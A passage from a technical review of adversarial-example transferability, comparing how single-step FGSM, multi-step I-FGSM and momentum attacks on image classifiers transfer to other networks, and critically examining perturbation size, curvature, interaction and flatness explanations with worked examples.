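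Liu and colleagues' comparison uses only 100 images, and its perturbations exceed the usual budget of 16. The fast gradient method and Adam can both change some pixels by much more than 23, so matching the root-mean-square size does not control the maximum change to a pixel. Adam also keeps running averages of past gradients, which makes it closer to an attack with momentum than to plain I-FGSM. The result shows that taking many steps need not reduce transfer, but it can't show how well I-FGSM would transfer at FGSM's perturbation size.

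In the same paper, lowering Adam's learning rate from 4 to 0.125 produced smaller perturbations, with a root-mean-square size between 1.2 and 1.6. These still fooled the source model on all 100 images, but they fooled the other networks on only about 8% on average, compared with about 80% for the larger perturbations. The loss, the optimiser and the success rate on the source model were the same in both cases. A perturbation can evidently be large enough to fool the source model but far too small to fool another network.

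The paper's map of predictions around one image suggests how this can happen. The region where VGG-16 classified the image correctly contained a small hole where its prediction was wrong, and the other four networks had no such hole. A perturbation that stops inside the hole fools only VGG-16. One that continues past the region's outer edge is more likely to fool the other networks too, because the outer edges for all five networks were close together.

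Random noise is much less effective at fooling networks than an adversarial perturbation of similar size. When Liu and colleagues added random noise with a root-mean-square size of about 23.6, the networks classified between 67% and 86% of the noisy images correctly.

### Adding steps without shrinking them

The comparison at equal size doesn't cover the number of steps, which is the setting most papers vary. In 2022, Zhang, Benz and colleagues pointed out that I-FGSM differs from FGSM in both step size and step count, and varied the two separately. They used a ResNet-50 as the source model, 1,000 ImageNet-style images from a 2017 attack competition, and a perturbation budget of 16.

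Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that, with the step size fixed, adding steps improved transfer, and with enough steps I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM. Larger steps also improved transfer, especially when the attack took few steps. Earlier work usually set the number of steps to ε/α, which stops the attack as soon as a pixel could have reached its limit. They concluded that I-FGSM had transferred badly because it took too few steps rather than too many.

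For their later tests they settled on 20 steps of size 4. The steps add up to 80, five times the budget, so a pixel has plenty of chances to recover from a reversal. With these settings, plain I-FGSM from ResNet-50 had the following success rates:

| Target model | Error rate |
|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 85.2% |
| MobileNet v2 | 77.3% |
| VGG-16 (with batch normalisation) | 76.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.4% |
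| Inception v3 | 34.8% |

In the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM attacks computed on a ResNet-50 with ten steps of size 1.6 fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of images and Inception v3 on 17.7%. Single-step FGSM fooled them on 54.6% and 32.8%. A longer I-FGSM attack roughly doubled I-FGSM's success rates, which put it far ahead of FGSM on VGG-16 and about level with it on Inception v3.

The two papers used different images and different versions of VGG-16, so their results are only roughly comparable. Even matching settings can give quite different success rates. Ten I-FGSM steps of 1.6 from Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 22.8% of images in Dong and colleagues' experiment and on 31.2% in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021). The 40-point gap on VGG-16 is much larger than this 8.4-point difference.

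Zhang, Benz and colleagues also recorded how far the correct class fell in the target model's ranking of 1,000 classes, a stricter test than whether it lost first place. After 20 steps of size 1, its average rank on other networks was only about 15. With steps of size 4, it fell to about 40 on other networks, compared with about 753 on the ResNet-50 source model. More and larger steps made the mistakes on other networks more frequent and more severe.

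In Dong and colleagues' 2017 test, transfer fell as the number of steps grew, but the steps also became shorter. Zhang, Benz and colleagues kept the step size α constant, which may explain why their results seem to contradict the earlier test.

The coin-toss calculation shows how strongly this choice affects the size of a perturbation. These are the average movements for a budget of 16, with clipping wherever a value would go past its limit:

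| Steps | α = 16/T | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 8.7 |

The perturbation shrinks with every few steps under one rule and grows under the other. Real gradient signs are not random, but the effect should have the same direction whenever the signs often reverse. Transfer falls when the perturbation shrinks and rises when it grows.

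The same calculation helps distinguish the earlier comparisons. FGSM usually transferred better in the original 2016 experiment, where 20 steps of 1 would give an average movement of 3.5 out of 16, and in Dong and colleagues' comparison, where ten steps of 1.6 would give 3.9. Both averages are a quarter of the budget or less. Wu and colleagues reported that multi-step attacks usually transferred better, and their five steps of 5 would give an average of 8.4 out of 15, a little over half the budget.

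More recent papers have also found that transfer falls as the number of steps increases, and have interpreted this as evidence about the gradient. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, ran I-FGSM on a ResNet-18 with one to five steps and a budget of 16. Two steps were enough to fool the source model on every image, and FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM with four or more steps. They inferred that gradient directions close to the clean image transfer better than directions further away. But they also used α = ε/T, so their curve has the same problem as the 2017 one, because the attacks that stayed closest to the clean image's gradient also made the largest changes.

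*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) extended the sweep to 20 steps and seven attacks. They used 10,000 ImageNet images and a VGG-16 as the source, and averaged success rates over other convolutional networks and two transformers. Plain I-FGSM's average success rate again fell as the number of steps increased. It was 36.1% with the usual ten steps and 51.6% at the best setting they tried. They describe the one-step attack as FGSM, which is only true if that step uses the whole perturbation budget, so the step size must have shrunk as the number of steps increased here too.

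The other six attacks in that sweep all use some form of momentum, and most improved at first with extra steps. One kept improving up to 20 steps, even though each step got shorter as the count rose. A method that keeps its direction steady loses less distance to reversals, so shorter steps do it less harm. Zhang, Yao and Wang concluded that each attack needs its own step count and that transfer is more sensitive to such basic settings than researchers had assumed. A ranking of attacks at ten steps can therefore partly reflect how well ten steps suits each attack.

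### Where size falls short as an explanation

Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that the transfer of I-FGSM correlates strongly with the L2 norm of its perturbation, which is the root-mean-square size multiplied by the square root of the number of pixel values. However, they noted that size can't be the only influence. FGSM moves practically every pixel value to its limit, so no other attack with the same limit can produce a noticeably larger perturbation. If transfer depended on size alone, I-FGSM could at best match FGSM. In their experiment, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM with a smaller perturbation, so it must have found better directions.

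Their experiment also doesn't separate the effect of perturbation size from the effect of direction. Adding steps at a fixed α enlarges the perturbation and gives the attack more chances to find a good direction on the source model. Comparing the transfer of I-FGSM at each step count with that of FGSM perturbations shrunk to the same size would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

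Wu and colleagues' VGG results also count against perturbation size as a complete explanation. A perturbation made using VGG-13 is the same size whichever network it is tested on, yet their five-step attack scored 32 points higher than FGSM on VGG-16 and 9 points lower on ResNet-18.

Tests of I-FGSM with unequal steps support the same conclusion. Zhang, Liu and colleagues reasoned that if the early directions transfer best, an attack should give them more weight. They tried four schedules of decreasing step sizes that still summed to the budget. Average success on the other networks rose by less than 3 points for every schedule, but stayed below FGSM's.

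The extra perturbation size helped little, even in the steepest of these schedules, where each step is about 37% as long as the one before. With ten steps and a budget of 16, the first step covers 10.1 and the other nine together cover 5.9. Even if those nine all went in the opposite direction, a pixel value would end up 4.2 from its original, unless it had been clipped at 0 or 255. If a coin toss decided the sign of each step, the value would end up 10.1 from its original on average, compared with 3.9 for ten equal steps. Yet when Zhang, Yao and Wang tested this schedule on attacks transferred from VGG-16, the success rate rose only from 36.1% to 37.8%.

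Two of the paper's other schedules did slightly worse than equal steps at that step count (35.9% and 35.7%), although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. The small gains are hard to reconcile with either theory. The steep schedule follows the clean image's gradient for most of its length and must change the image more than equal steps typically do, so both theories predict a clear improvement.

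Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues gave a more direct counterexample in 2021. They replaced the sign in I-FGSM with the gradient itself, scaled so that the average pixel still moved by α in each step. This raised the average movement only from about 3.2 to 3.8, compared with 9.8 for momentum. Yet across four networks outside the source group, their method produced the chosen label 5.0% of the time on average, compared with 3.5% for momentum and 0.8% for plain I-FGSM. On ResNet-152, however, momentum was slightly ahead in the plain comparison and clearly ahead in several variants of the attack.

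Comparing the perturbations by average pixel movement may exaggerate their difference in size. Most gradient entries are close to zero and a few are large, so steps proportional to the gradient barely move most pixels and push a few to their limits. Such a perturbation has a larger root-mean-square size than its average suggests, and the paper gives only the average. The success rates are also very low, as is usual when an attack must produce a particular wrong label. Still, these perturbations transferred better on average than ones that moved the typical pixel more than twice as far. Taking the sign of the gradient turns its tiny entries into full-size steps, which may waste much of the perturbation budget on directions that don't matter.

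### Step size against defended networks

The best step size also depends on whether the target network was adversarially trained, meaning trained on perturbed images so that it would resist them. Xie and colleagues computed attacks on an Inception v3 with a budget of 16 and ten step sizes from 1.6 to 16. They ran each attack for 50 steps and tracked its success along the way. The targets were three ordinary networks and three adversarially trained ones.

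The attack added momentum, random image resizing and gradient smoothing to I-FGSM. People use all three to improve transfer, and the findings may not hold without them.

Extending the attack from 10 steps to 50 raised its success rate against the ordinary networks by an average of 6.9 points across the step sizes. On these networks, attacks with larger steps reached a high success rate sooner and had a higher final rate. Smaller steps worked better against the defended networks.

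Xie and colleagues suggested that an ordinary target model's loss is similar enough to the source model's for a coarse search to find a good point, while a defended model's loss is less similar and requires a finer search. They did not measure the similarity to test this. The step size also limits which perturbations an attack can produce. Except near the ends of the pixel scale, steps of 16 can only leave a pixel at its original value or 16 above or below it, while steps of 1.6 allow 21 different values. Defended networks may respond differently to the coarser, three-level perturbations, regardless of the shape of the loss.

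Against the defended networks, success first rose with the number of steps and then fell. Xie and colleagues attributed the fall to overfitting. Perturbation size explains this fall less easily than it explains anything in the curves with shrinking steps. The step size was constant and the attack used momentum, so there is no obvious reason for the perturbation to have become smaller in the later steps. Reporting the perturbation's size at each step would have settled the matter, but they didn't do so. Still, of all these sweeps, this one gives the best evidence that extra steps can themselves reduce transfer.

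A supplementary test by Dong and colleagues shows a similar split between ordinary and defended targets. They limited the root-mean-square size of the perturbation to 16, rather than limiting the largest change to any one pixel, and used six networks together as the source. The multi-step attack had a higher success rate than the single-step attack on three of the four held-out ordinary networks, with 65.3% against 52.7% on Inception v3. It had a lower success rate on all three defended networks, and the largest gap was on the defended Inception-ResNet v2, with 19.9% against 32.4%. The single-step attack uses the full perturbation size allowed, whereas a multi-step attack uses less if its direction changes between steps. Smaller perturbations could therefore have contributed to the multi-step attack's losses on the defended networks, but they would have made its wins on the ordinary ones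 harder to achieve.

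## Mathematical explanations of overfitting to the source model

Perturbation size explains much of the gap in transfer between single-step and multi-step attacks, but it doesn't explain some results. The usual explanation for those is overfitting to the source model, which Kurakin and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues all suggested. The term comes from machine learning and needs a careful definition when applied to a perturbation.

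### The analogy with training

A network overfits when further training keeps lowering its error on the training data but raises its error on new data. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, set out the matching parts for an attack:

| Training a network | Computing a perturbation |
|---|---|
| Weights | Altered image |
| Training data | Source model |
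| Test data | Target models |

Under this interpretation, a multi-step attack overfits if its later steps raise the loss on the source model while lowering it on the target models. A growing gap between the two losses isn't enough to show overfitting, because both may still be rising.

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the analogy in formulas. Let L_P(z) be the average loss on an altered image z over all the networks that a training procedure could produce, and L_E(z) the average over the N source models that the attacker actually has. The attacker maximises L_E, hoping that L_P will also be high. The transferability error of the resulting image z is L_P(z*) − L_P(z), where z* is the allowed image with the highest L_P. This error is at most twice the largest difference between L_P and L_E. Learning theory has a similar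 inequality, with the roles of model and data swapped.

An attack with one source model corresponds to training on a single example, and the theory gives no guarantee in that case. Yao and colleagues derive an upper bound on the transferability error that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of source models. At 95% confidence and N = 1, one term of the bound is more than nine times the largest possible loss. Even in the most favourable case, that term doesn't fall below the largest possible loss until N reaches 92.

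Learning theory usually assumes that data points are independent, but networks trained on the same photographs have a lot in common. Yao and colleagues used a newer theorem to avoid this assumption. A more serious problem is that test data should come from the same distribution as the training data, and the procedure that produces VGG networks never produces a ResNet. If a perturbation fools VGGs but not ResNets, as in some of Wu and colleagues' tests, it may exploit something that all VGGs share rather than a peculiarity of the source model.

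The length of training also has no good counterpart in the attack. More training usually moves the weights further from their starting values, but when α = ε/T, more attack steps usually leave the pixels closer to their starting values.

Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks as source models and a ResNet-18 as the target, on three datasets of small images, and ran an attack with momentum for 20 steps. Its success rate rose steadily, so the experiments don't show overfitting in the strict sense, where transfer falls as the attack continues. The researchers call the later steps a potential "over-fitting" phase because of how the networks' predictions varied.

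### How repeated steps favour curved directions

If the loss were linear, the gradient would never change, and many small steps would produce the same perturbation as one large step. Any difference between the attacks must therefore come from the loss's curvature. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) compared the two attacks mathematically. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), by largely the same group, gave an explicit solution.

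They simplify the attack. Each step moves the image by α times the gradient itself, with no sign operation and no clipping. The loss is quadratic, so a displacement δ changes the gradient from g to g + Hδ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives whose entry H_ab gives the rate at which the gradient for pixel a changes as pixel b moves. The rule for each step is then

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + α(g + Hδₜ)

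A quadratic loss has a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of H, along which this rule acts separately. Take one of them, with curvature λ, and let γ be the gradient's component along it. If dₜ is the distance moved in that direction after t steps, then

dₜ₊₁ = (1 + αλ)dₜ + αγ, which gives d_T = γ · ((1 + αλ)^T − 1)/λ

If the total β = αT stays fixed while the number of steps T goes to infinity, the distance approaches γ(exp(βλ) − 1)/λ, or βγ if λ is zero. A single step of size β moves βγ in each direction, regardless of curvature. Repeated steps therefore stretch the perturbation along the directions in which the loss curves upwards most sharply.

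Suppose β = 1 and there are two directions, with curvatures 3 and 0 and a gradient component of 1 in each:

| Number of steps | Perturbation | Rescaled to the single step's length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1.75, 1) | (1.23, 0.70) |
| 10 | (4.26, 1) | (1.38, 0.32) |
| Infinitely many | (6.36, 1) | (1.40, 0.22) |

The first component grows because each step along the curved direction increases the gradient used for the next step. At equal perturbation length, the infinite-step attack barely moves along the flat direction.

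Whether this harms transfer depends on the target model's curvature. Give the target the same gradient as the source at the clean image. The rise in its loss is then the gradient times the displacement, plus half the curvature times the displacement squared, added up over the two directions. For the two equal-length perturbations in the first and last rows, the rises are:

| Target model | Single step | Infinitely many steps |
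|---|---|---|
| Same curvature as the source | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| No curvature | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Curvature of 3 in the other direction only | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The multi-step attack works better on the target than the single-step attack if the target shares the source's curvature, and worse if it doesn't. This dependence is a precise form of overfitting, but we can't tell from the algebra which case applies to two real networks.

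### From curvature to interaction

Wang, Ren and colleagues describe the effect of curvature in terms of interaction, the part of a perturbation's effect that arises only when two of its regions are present together. If one region raises the loss by 1 on its own, another raises it by 2, and the two together raise it by 5, their interaction is 5 − (1 + 2) = 2. It would be negative if the two together raised the loss by less than 3.

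With more than two regions, the effect of a pair depends on which others are present. The papers average over these cases using Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's reward among its players. Let v(S) be the rise in loss when the attacker perturbs only the regions in the set S, and let n be the number of regions. The Shapley value of region a is

φ(a) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with a) − v(S)]

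where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out a. This is the average amount that a adds when the regions join in random order. The interaction I_ab is the Shapley value of a and b treated as one player, minus the value of a when b is always absent and the value of b when a is always absent.

For a quadratic loss, I_ab reduces to δₐH_abδ_b, and the total over all pairs is δᵀHδ. In the two-direction example, this total is 3 times the square of δ's first component, and it rises from 3 for the single step to about 5.9 for the infinite-step attack at equal length. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that the infinite-step attack always has at least as much total interaction as the single step, both at equal β and at equal length.

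Their total includes each region's interaction with itself, δₐ²Hₐₐ, although "interaction" usually means an effect between different things. If the two directions in the example are two individual pixels, the whole 5.9 is self-interaction. If they run diagonally across two pixels, the equal-length perturbations are (1.41, 0) and (1.14, 0.83). The interaction between the pixels is then 0 for the first and about 2.9 for the second, while the self-interaction is 3 for both. The papers' measurements use a formula that counts only interaction between different regions.

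The theorem concerns interaction and doesn't involve a target model. To connect it to transfer, Wang, Ren and colleagues started from the earlier finding that multi-step attacks transfer less well, and proposed that more interaction is associated with less transfer. Their argument therefore assumes the transfer gap, and the link between interaction and transfer needs separate evidence.

They looked for it on two ResNets and two DenseNets, testing perturbations from each ResNet on the DenseNets and from each DenseNet on the ResNets. The 2022 version used 50 ImageNet images. For each image, they ran gradient descent on an objective that combined the loss with a penalty on the perturbation, and varied the penalty's strength and form. Every run stopped when the perturbation reached the same L2 norm, so differences in L2 norm can't explain the results. They measured interaction on the source model.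 They measured transfer on the target model, by how much the perturbation raised the highest wrong class's score relative to the correct class's score. Interaction and transfer had a strong negative correlation.

This is good evidence that interaction and transfer are related, at least for these two families. However, all the perturbations came from repeated gradient steps, so the experiment doesn't compare one step with many. Each data point also averages over all the images at one penalty setting, so the results don't show whether interaction predicts transfer for a particular image.

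The 2022 paper adds a theoretical argument for the correlation. A further theorem, about single-step perturbations, shows that interaction is smaller when the source model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. If the source model instead has "dog" as a clear runner-up to "cat", the attack pushes the image towards "dog". The argument then assumes that networks differ in their runner-up classes, so much of this change may do little to fool a target model whose runner-up is "horse".

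Liu and colleagues computed single-step perturbations on VGG-16 and examined the images that two networks both misclassified. The two networks assigned the same wrong class to 13% to 43% of these images, depending on the attack and the pair of networks. Networks therefore usually predict different wrong classes, but their predictions match far more often than they would by chance with 1,000 classes. An untargeted attack also doesn't need the predictions to match, because lowering the correct class's score may be enough, whichever class replaces it.

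The group used the same algebra to explain why momentum helps transfer. They analysed a version in which each step follows the plain average of all the gradients so far, instead of Dong and colleagues' rule. Early gradients then slow the growth along curved directions. In the two-direction example, the infinite-step perturbation shrinks from (6.36, 1) to (2.05, 1), and the total interaction at equal length falls from 5.9 to about 4.8.

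### Where the derivation departs from real attacks

The derivation leaves out the sign operation that FGSM and I-FGSM apply to each gradient entry. If the two directions in the example are individual pixels, including this operation removes the effect entirely. Both gradient entries stay positive, so ten sign steps of 0.1 end at (1, 1), the same point FGSM reaches. With α = ε/T, I-FGSM can differ from FGSM only where a gradient entry changes sign or vanishes along the way, which is a different mechanism from steady growth along a curved direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that tiny sign steps roughly approximate the gradient in a complex network, but they do not prove it. The derivation suits L2 attacks better because they rescale each gradient to a fixed length, which changes the length of a tiny step but not its direction.

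The 2022 analysis treats the loss as quadratic, which is a problem for long attacks. It also assumes that the perturbation hardly changes which units in the network are active, so the class scores are linear in the image and all the curvature comes from converting them into probabilities and a loss. With two classes and a probability of 0.9 for the correct one, the slope of the cross-entropy loss against the score difference is 0.1. It can grow at most tenfold, to 1, and it levels off once the network is confidently wrong. In the quadratic version, the gradient along the curved direction grows about twentyfold by β = 1 and keeps growing without limit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues fooled a ResNet-18 on every image with two steps, so an attack of ten or twenty steps may take most of them where the loss has little of the assumed curvature.

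The derivation gives a different result for attacks that aim for a chosen label. These lower a loss instead of raising it, so the factor becomes (1 − exp(−βλ))/λ. For a curvature of 3 and β = 1 this is 0.32, so repeated steps now favour the flat direction. But the iterative least-likely attack had the weakest transfer of all in the 2016 experiment, and concentration along sharply curved directions can't explain that, at least under the paper's assumptions.

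Liu and colleagues' comparison at equal root-mean-square size is closer to the theorem's setting than any test with FGSM, because their fast gradient method is the single step that the theorem describes. The single step clearly transferred better only when GoogLeNet was the source model, which is weak support for the theory. The comparison is also an imperfect test because they used Adam rather than plain gradient steps and maximised log(1 − p), where p is the correct class's probability. With two classes, this loss curves in the opposite direction to cross-entropy.

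Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that transfer rises with more steps of fixed size, which is harder to explain with the theory. Adding steps at a fixed α increases β, which makes the perturbation more concentrated but also larger in every direction. The larger size could help transfer more than the concentration hurts it, so rising transfer by itself does not contradict the theory.

The proposed rule that attacks with more interaction transfer less well is harder to reconcile with the finding that I-FGSM overtook FGSM while using a smaller perturbation. The source and target may share much of their curvature, as in the first row of the second table, but then the attack with more interaction transfers better, which contradicts the rule. A theory that covers both outcomes needs a term for how similar the two networks are. Wu and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their multi-step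 attack did best between related networks.

### Gradients and decision boundaries across networks

The simplest measure of similarity is the angle between the two networks' gradients. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis and colleagues derived it from a linear approximation. Let ĝ be the source model's gradient and g the target's. The best L2 perturbation of length ε on the source is εĝ/‖ĝ‖, and it raises the target's loss by εĝ·g/‖ĝ‖. An attacker with full access to the target could raise it by ε‖g‖. The ratio of the two is

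R = ĝ·g / (‖ĝ‖‖g‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. If it is 0.5, the transferred attack increases the loss half as much as a direct attack would.

They tested the measure on handwritten 8s and 9s, using several kinds of simple classifier and small neural networks with two hidden layers. They trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 digits. Pairs with better-aligned gradients had more similar perturbations and a higher ratio of transferred error to direct error, and both correlations were statistically significant. Tests on Android malware confirmed the main findings. Their attack took many gradient steps, so on these small models the gradient at the clean input helped predict where a long attack would end up.

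Demontis and colleagues also measured something close to overfitting in the statistical sense. They retrained each source model on ten different samples of data and recorded how much its loss at a given input varied. Attacks from source models with more variable losses transferred less well. Strongly regularised models, which learn smoother functions, made better sources. They attribute these results to local peaks in a complex model's loss, which lie close to the clean input and move when the training data change. If an attack stops on one of these peaks, a model trained on different data may not have a peak there.

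In large image networks, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of their five ImageNet models. They rightly call the gradients almost orthogonal, although the cosines are larger than chance would produce. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values (an image 224 pixels on a side) would typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude, with an average near zero. According to the linear formula, a transferred perturbation should raise the target's loss by only 1% to 4% as much as a direct attack. But single-step perturbations from these models, with a root-mean-square size of about 23, fooled the other networks on roughly 80% of images, so the gradients at the clean image can't explain transfer over such a distance.

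The networks' decision boundaries, which separate the images a network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, agree much better, as the closely matching outer edges in Liu and colleagues' map of predictions suggested. That map shows a plane containing VGG-16's gradient direction and a random direction perpendicular to it. For all five networks, the boundary was nearer along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. Moving opposite to the gradient, which should make the correct class more probable, also reached the boundary much sooner than moving in the random direction. Evidently, the slope at the clean image was no longer reliable at that distance. The map covers only one plane through one image, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show how common it is.

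Two networks can have nearly orthogonal gradients but similar decision boundaries if their losses share a broad shape and differ in fine local variation. Suppose that each gradient is the sum of a common part and a private part, and that the private parts are unrelated between networks. If the gradients of two networks have a cosine of 0.02 with each other, each has a cosine of √0.02, or about 0.14, with the common direction. Averaging ten gradients whose private parts are also unrelated to one another would raise the cosine with the common direction to about 0.41.

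On this account, extra steps could either help or harm transfer. Small steps keep the image in one neighbourhood, where successive gradients probably have similar components specific to the source model, which add up. Larger steps sample more distant points, where these components may partly cancel. That would fit Zhang, Benz and colleagues' finding that more and larger steps improve transfer, but it remains a conjecture without measurements of how these components change along an attack's path.

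Tramèr and colleagues reported a cosine of 0.13 between single-step and multi-step perturbations on Inception v3, which means the two were nearly perpendicular. If both attacks moved every pixel value by the full budget, this cosine would mean that they agreed on the direction for 56.5% of the values, compared with 50% by chance. Two attacks with the same loss also share their first step, which in a ten-step attack would be enough to give a cosine of about 0.32 if all the later signs were random. A value of 0.13 suggests either a much longer attack or later steps that partly undid the first. The cosine between the single-step and infinite-step perturbations in the two-direction example is much higher, at 0.81. The quadratic theory can produce a value as low as 0.13, but only if strong curvature magnifies a small part of the original gradient until it dominates.

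### Flatness and bounds on transfer

A perturbation that suits only the source model can also be described as ending on a narrow peak of the loss. If the target's loss is a slightly shifted copy of the source's, an image on a broad, or "flat", plateau will keep its high loss on the target, but one on a narrow peak may not. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) reports that flatter adversarial examples transfer better in experiments, but says that the theory behind this remains underexplored. *RobustBlack* (2024), which tested attacks against strong defences, describes the results on flatness as conflicting.

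Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory* (2024), challenged the idea that flatness is enough. Let D(z) be the target model's loss on an image z minus the source model's loss. They derive an upper limit on the average of D(x + δ)² with three parts:

- the difference between the two models' losses and gradients on clean images;
- the squared length of the source model's gradient at the altered image, which is small at a flat point;
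- the size of the second derivatives at the altered image.

The second and third parts are both multiplied by the squared length of the perturbation. An attack that reduces only the gradient can leave the second derivatives large, so a small gradient doesn't guarantee a small limit. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with the function sin(x²), where the points with the smallest slope aren't those with the smallest sum of slope and second derivative.

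In the two-direction example, this theory ranks the attacks in the same order as the interaction theory. The source model's gradient is (4, 1), with length 4.1, at the end of the single step, and about (5.2, 1), with length 5.3, at the end of the infinite-step perturbation of equal size. The second derivatives are the same at both points, so the longer gradient gives the multi-step attack the looser limit.

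However, a loose upper limit doesn't imply poor transfer. The limit also grows with the size of the perturbation, whereas Dong and colleagues found that larger perturbations transfer better. Fan and colleagues expect the first part of the limit to be small in practice because both models do well on clean images. The near-zero cosines that Liu and colleagues found between different models' gradients are evidence against this, because if two gradients have equal length and are at right angles, their difference is about 1.4 times as long as either.

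The paper's argument also has a gap where it moves from the difference in losses to the target's loss itself. Let K be the upper limit on the squared difference, L the source's loss and L′ the target's. The paper states that L′² ≥ |L² − K|, but this doesn't follow from (L′ − L)² ≤ K. For example, if L = 2, L′ = 1 and K = 1, the limit holds, but L′² is 1 and |L² − K| is 3. The limit does imply the weaker statement L′ ≥ L − √K.

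A 2021 result by Yang and colleagues bounds transfer using the similarity of the two models' gradients, the size of those gradients and the smoothness of the losses. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) restates the result and its condition that the perturbation be small. The theorem requires, among other things, that the smoothness constant times the squared length of the perturbation stay below a minimum loss. A budget of 16 allows a length of about 32 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which multiplies the smoothness constant by more than 1,000. Unless the loss is extremely smooth, the theorem doesn't apply to the usual ImageNet attacks.

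More recent bounds include the difference between models as a separate term. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives an upper bound on the attacker's expected failure on target models. The bound adds the worst failure on the source models anywhere near the altered image, a measure of the discrepancy between source and target models, and some smaller terms. Flatness lowers the first term, but the bound implies better transfer only if the attacker also controls the discrepancy.

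Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, distinguish two kinds of flatness around an adversarial example. They use the negative of the usual loss, so lower values are better for the attacker. Zeroth-order flatness is the largest rise in this loss within a radius ξ of the example. First-order flatness is ξ times the largest gradient norm within that radius. They argue that attacks that pursue only one kind can settle in a region that seems flat but has sharp changes nearby, which they call deceptive flatness. Their attack combines both measures, and they report that it transfers better than six earlier attacks.

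The two measures aren't independent. If the radius ξ is an ordinary straight-line distance, the loss can't rise within it by more than ξ times the largest gradient there, so an exact calculation of first-order flatness would detect any sharp rise inside the radius. Deceptive flatness must come from changes outside the radius, or from an attack that samples too few points to find the changes inside it. It is therefore partly a problem of search rather than a new property of the loss.

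None of these bounds contains the number of steps. They allow a multi-step attack to improve transfer by raising the source model's loss and to reduce it by ending at a sharper point. In all of them, a stronger effect on the source is an advantage if the other terms stay the same, so they don't support the 2016 suggestion that success on the source itself causes poor transfer. Like perturbation size, flatness can't explain Wu and colleagues' VGG results. The loss of VGG-13 is equally flat or sharp at the end of a perturbation computed on it whatever the target, so only a term that depends on the target can explain why a different attack transfers better when the target changes.

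## Experiments that change how the steps are taken

Researchers have proposed three reasons why multi-step attacks can transfer less well, and theory does not settle which is correct. The later steps may fit the source model too closely, the steps may change direction too often, or the final perturbation may be too small. If fixing one of these flaws improves transfer, that supports the corresponding explanation, provided the fix changed nothing else about the attack. Fixes usually do have other effects, so the useful experiments are those in which two explanations predict different results.

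### Momentum

The momentum attack that Dong and colleagues introduced in 2017 keeps a running total of the gradients and steps along the sign of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁,  xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total starts at zero. The attack divides each gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries because gradients vary in scale from step to step. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over. With μ = 0 the attack is the same as I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 every gradient so far counts equally. Dong and colleagues tried values of μ from 0 to 2, and transfer peaked at about 1.

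With a budget of 16 and ten steps, momentum perturbations from Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 48.8% of images, compared with 22.8% for I-FGSM and 28.2% for FGSM. Both multi-step attacks fooled the source model every time. Over all twelve pairs of ordinary networks, the average success rate was 52% for momentum, 24% for I-FGSM and 29% for FGSM. An attack can therefore fool its source almost every time and still transfer far better than FGSM, so the 2016 suggestion that success on the source comes at the expense of transfer does not hold as a general rule.

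Dong and colleagues attributed the better transfer with momentum to steadier directions. They measured the cosine similarity of successive perturbations on Inception v3, averaged over 1,000 images, and found it higher with momentum than without. They argued that a steady attack is less likely to get stuck in a region where only the source model is wrong, like the small hole that Liu and colleagues found in VGG-16's map. But steadier steps also make larger perturbations, and in the measurements by Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues, momentum tripled the average pixel change. The similarity measurement doesn't show whether transfer improves because the directions are steadier or because the perturbations are larger.

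The comparison with FGSM is more informative, because FGSM already uses nearly the whole budget. The two-pixel example from the first section shows what momentum would achieve if it only delayed reversals. The source model's loss in that example rises by 5u + 1.5v − uv, and four steps of I-FGSM end at (4, 0). With momentum, the gradient at the third step is (3, −0.5), but the earlier positive entries for the second pixel outweigh the new negative one. The attack therefore continues to (3, 3), turns one step later than I-FGSM and ends at (4, 2). The loss rises by 15 on the source, between FGSM's 10 and I-FGSM's 20, and by 23 on the target, between I-FGSM's 20 and FGSM's 26. If the target has a similar bend, momentum is still never the best of the three, however strong the bend is. On real networks, however, momentum beat both other attacks on all twelve pairs, so it must have found better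 directions than FGSM.

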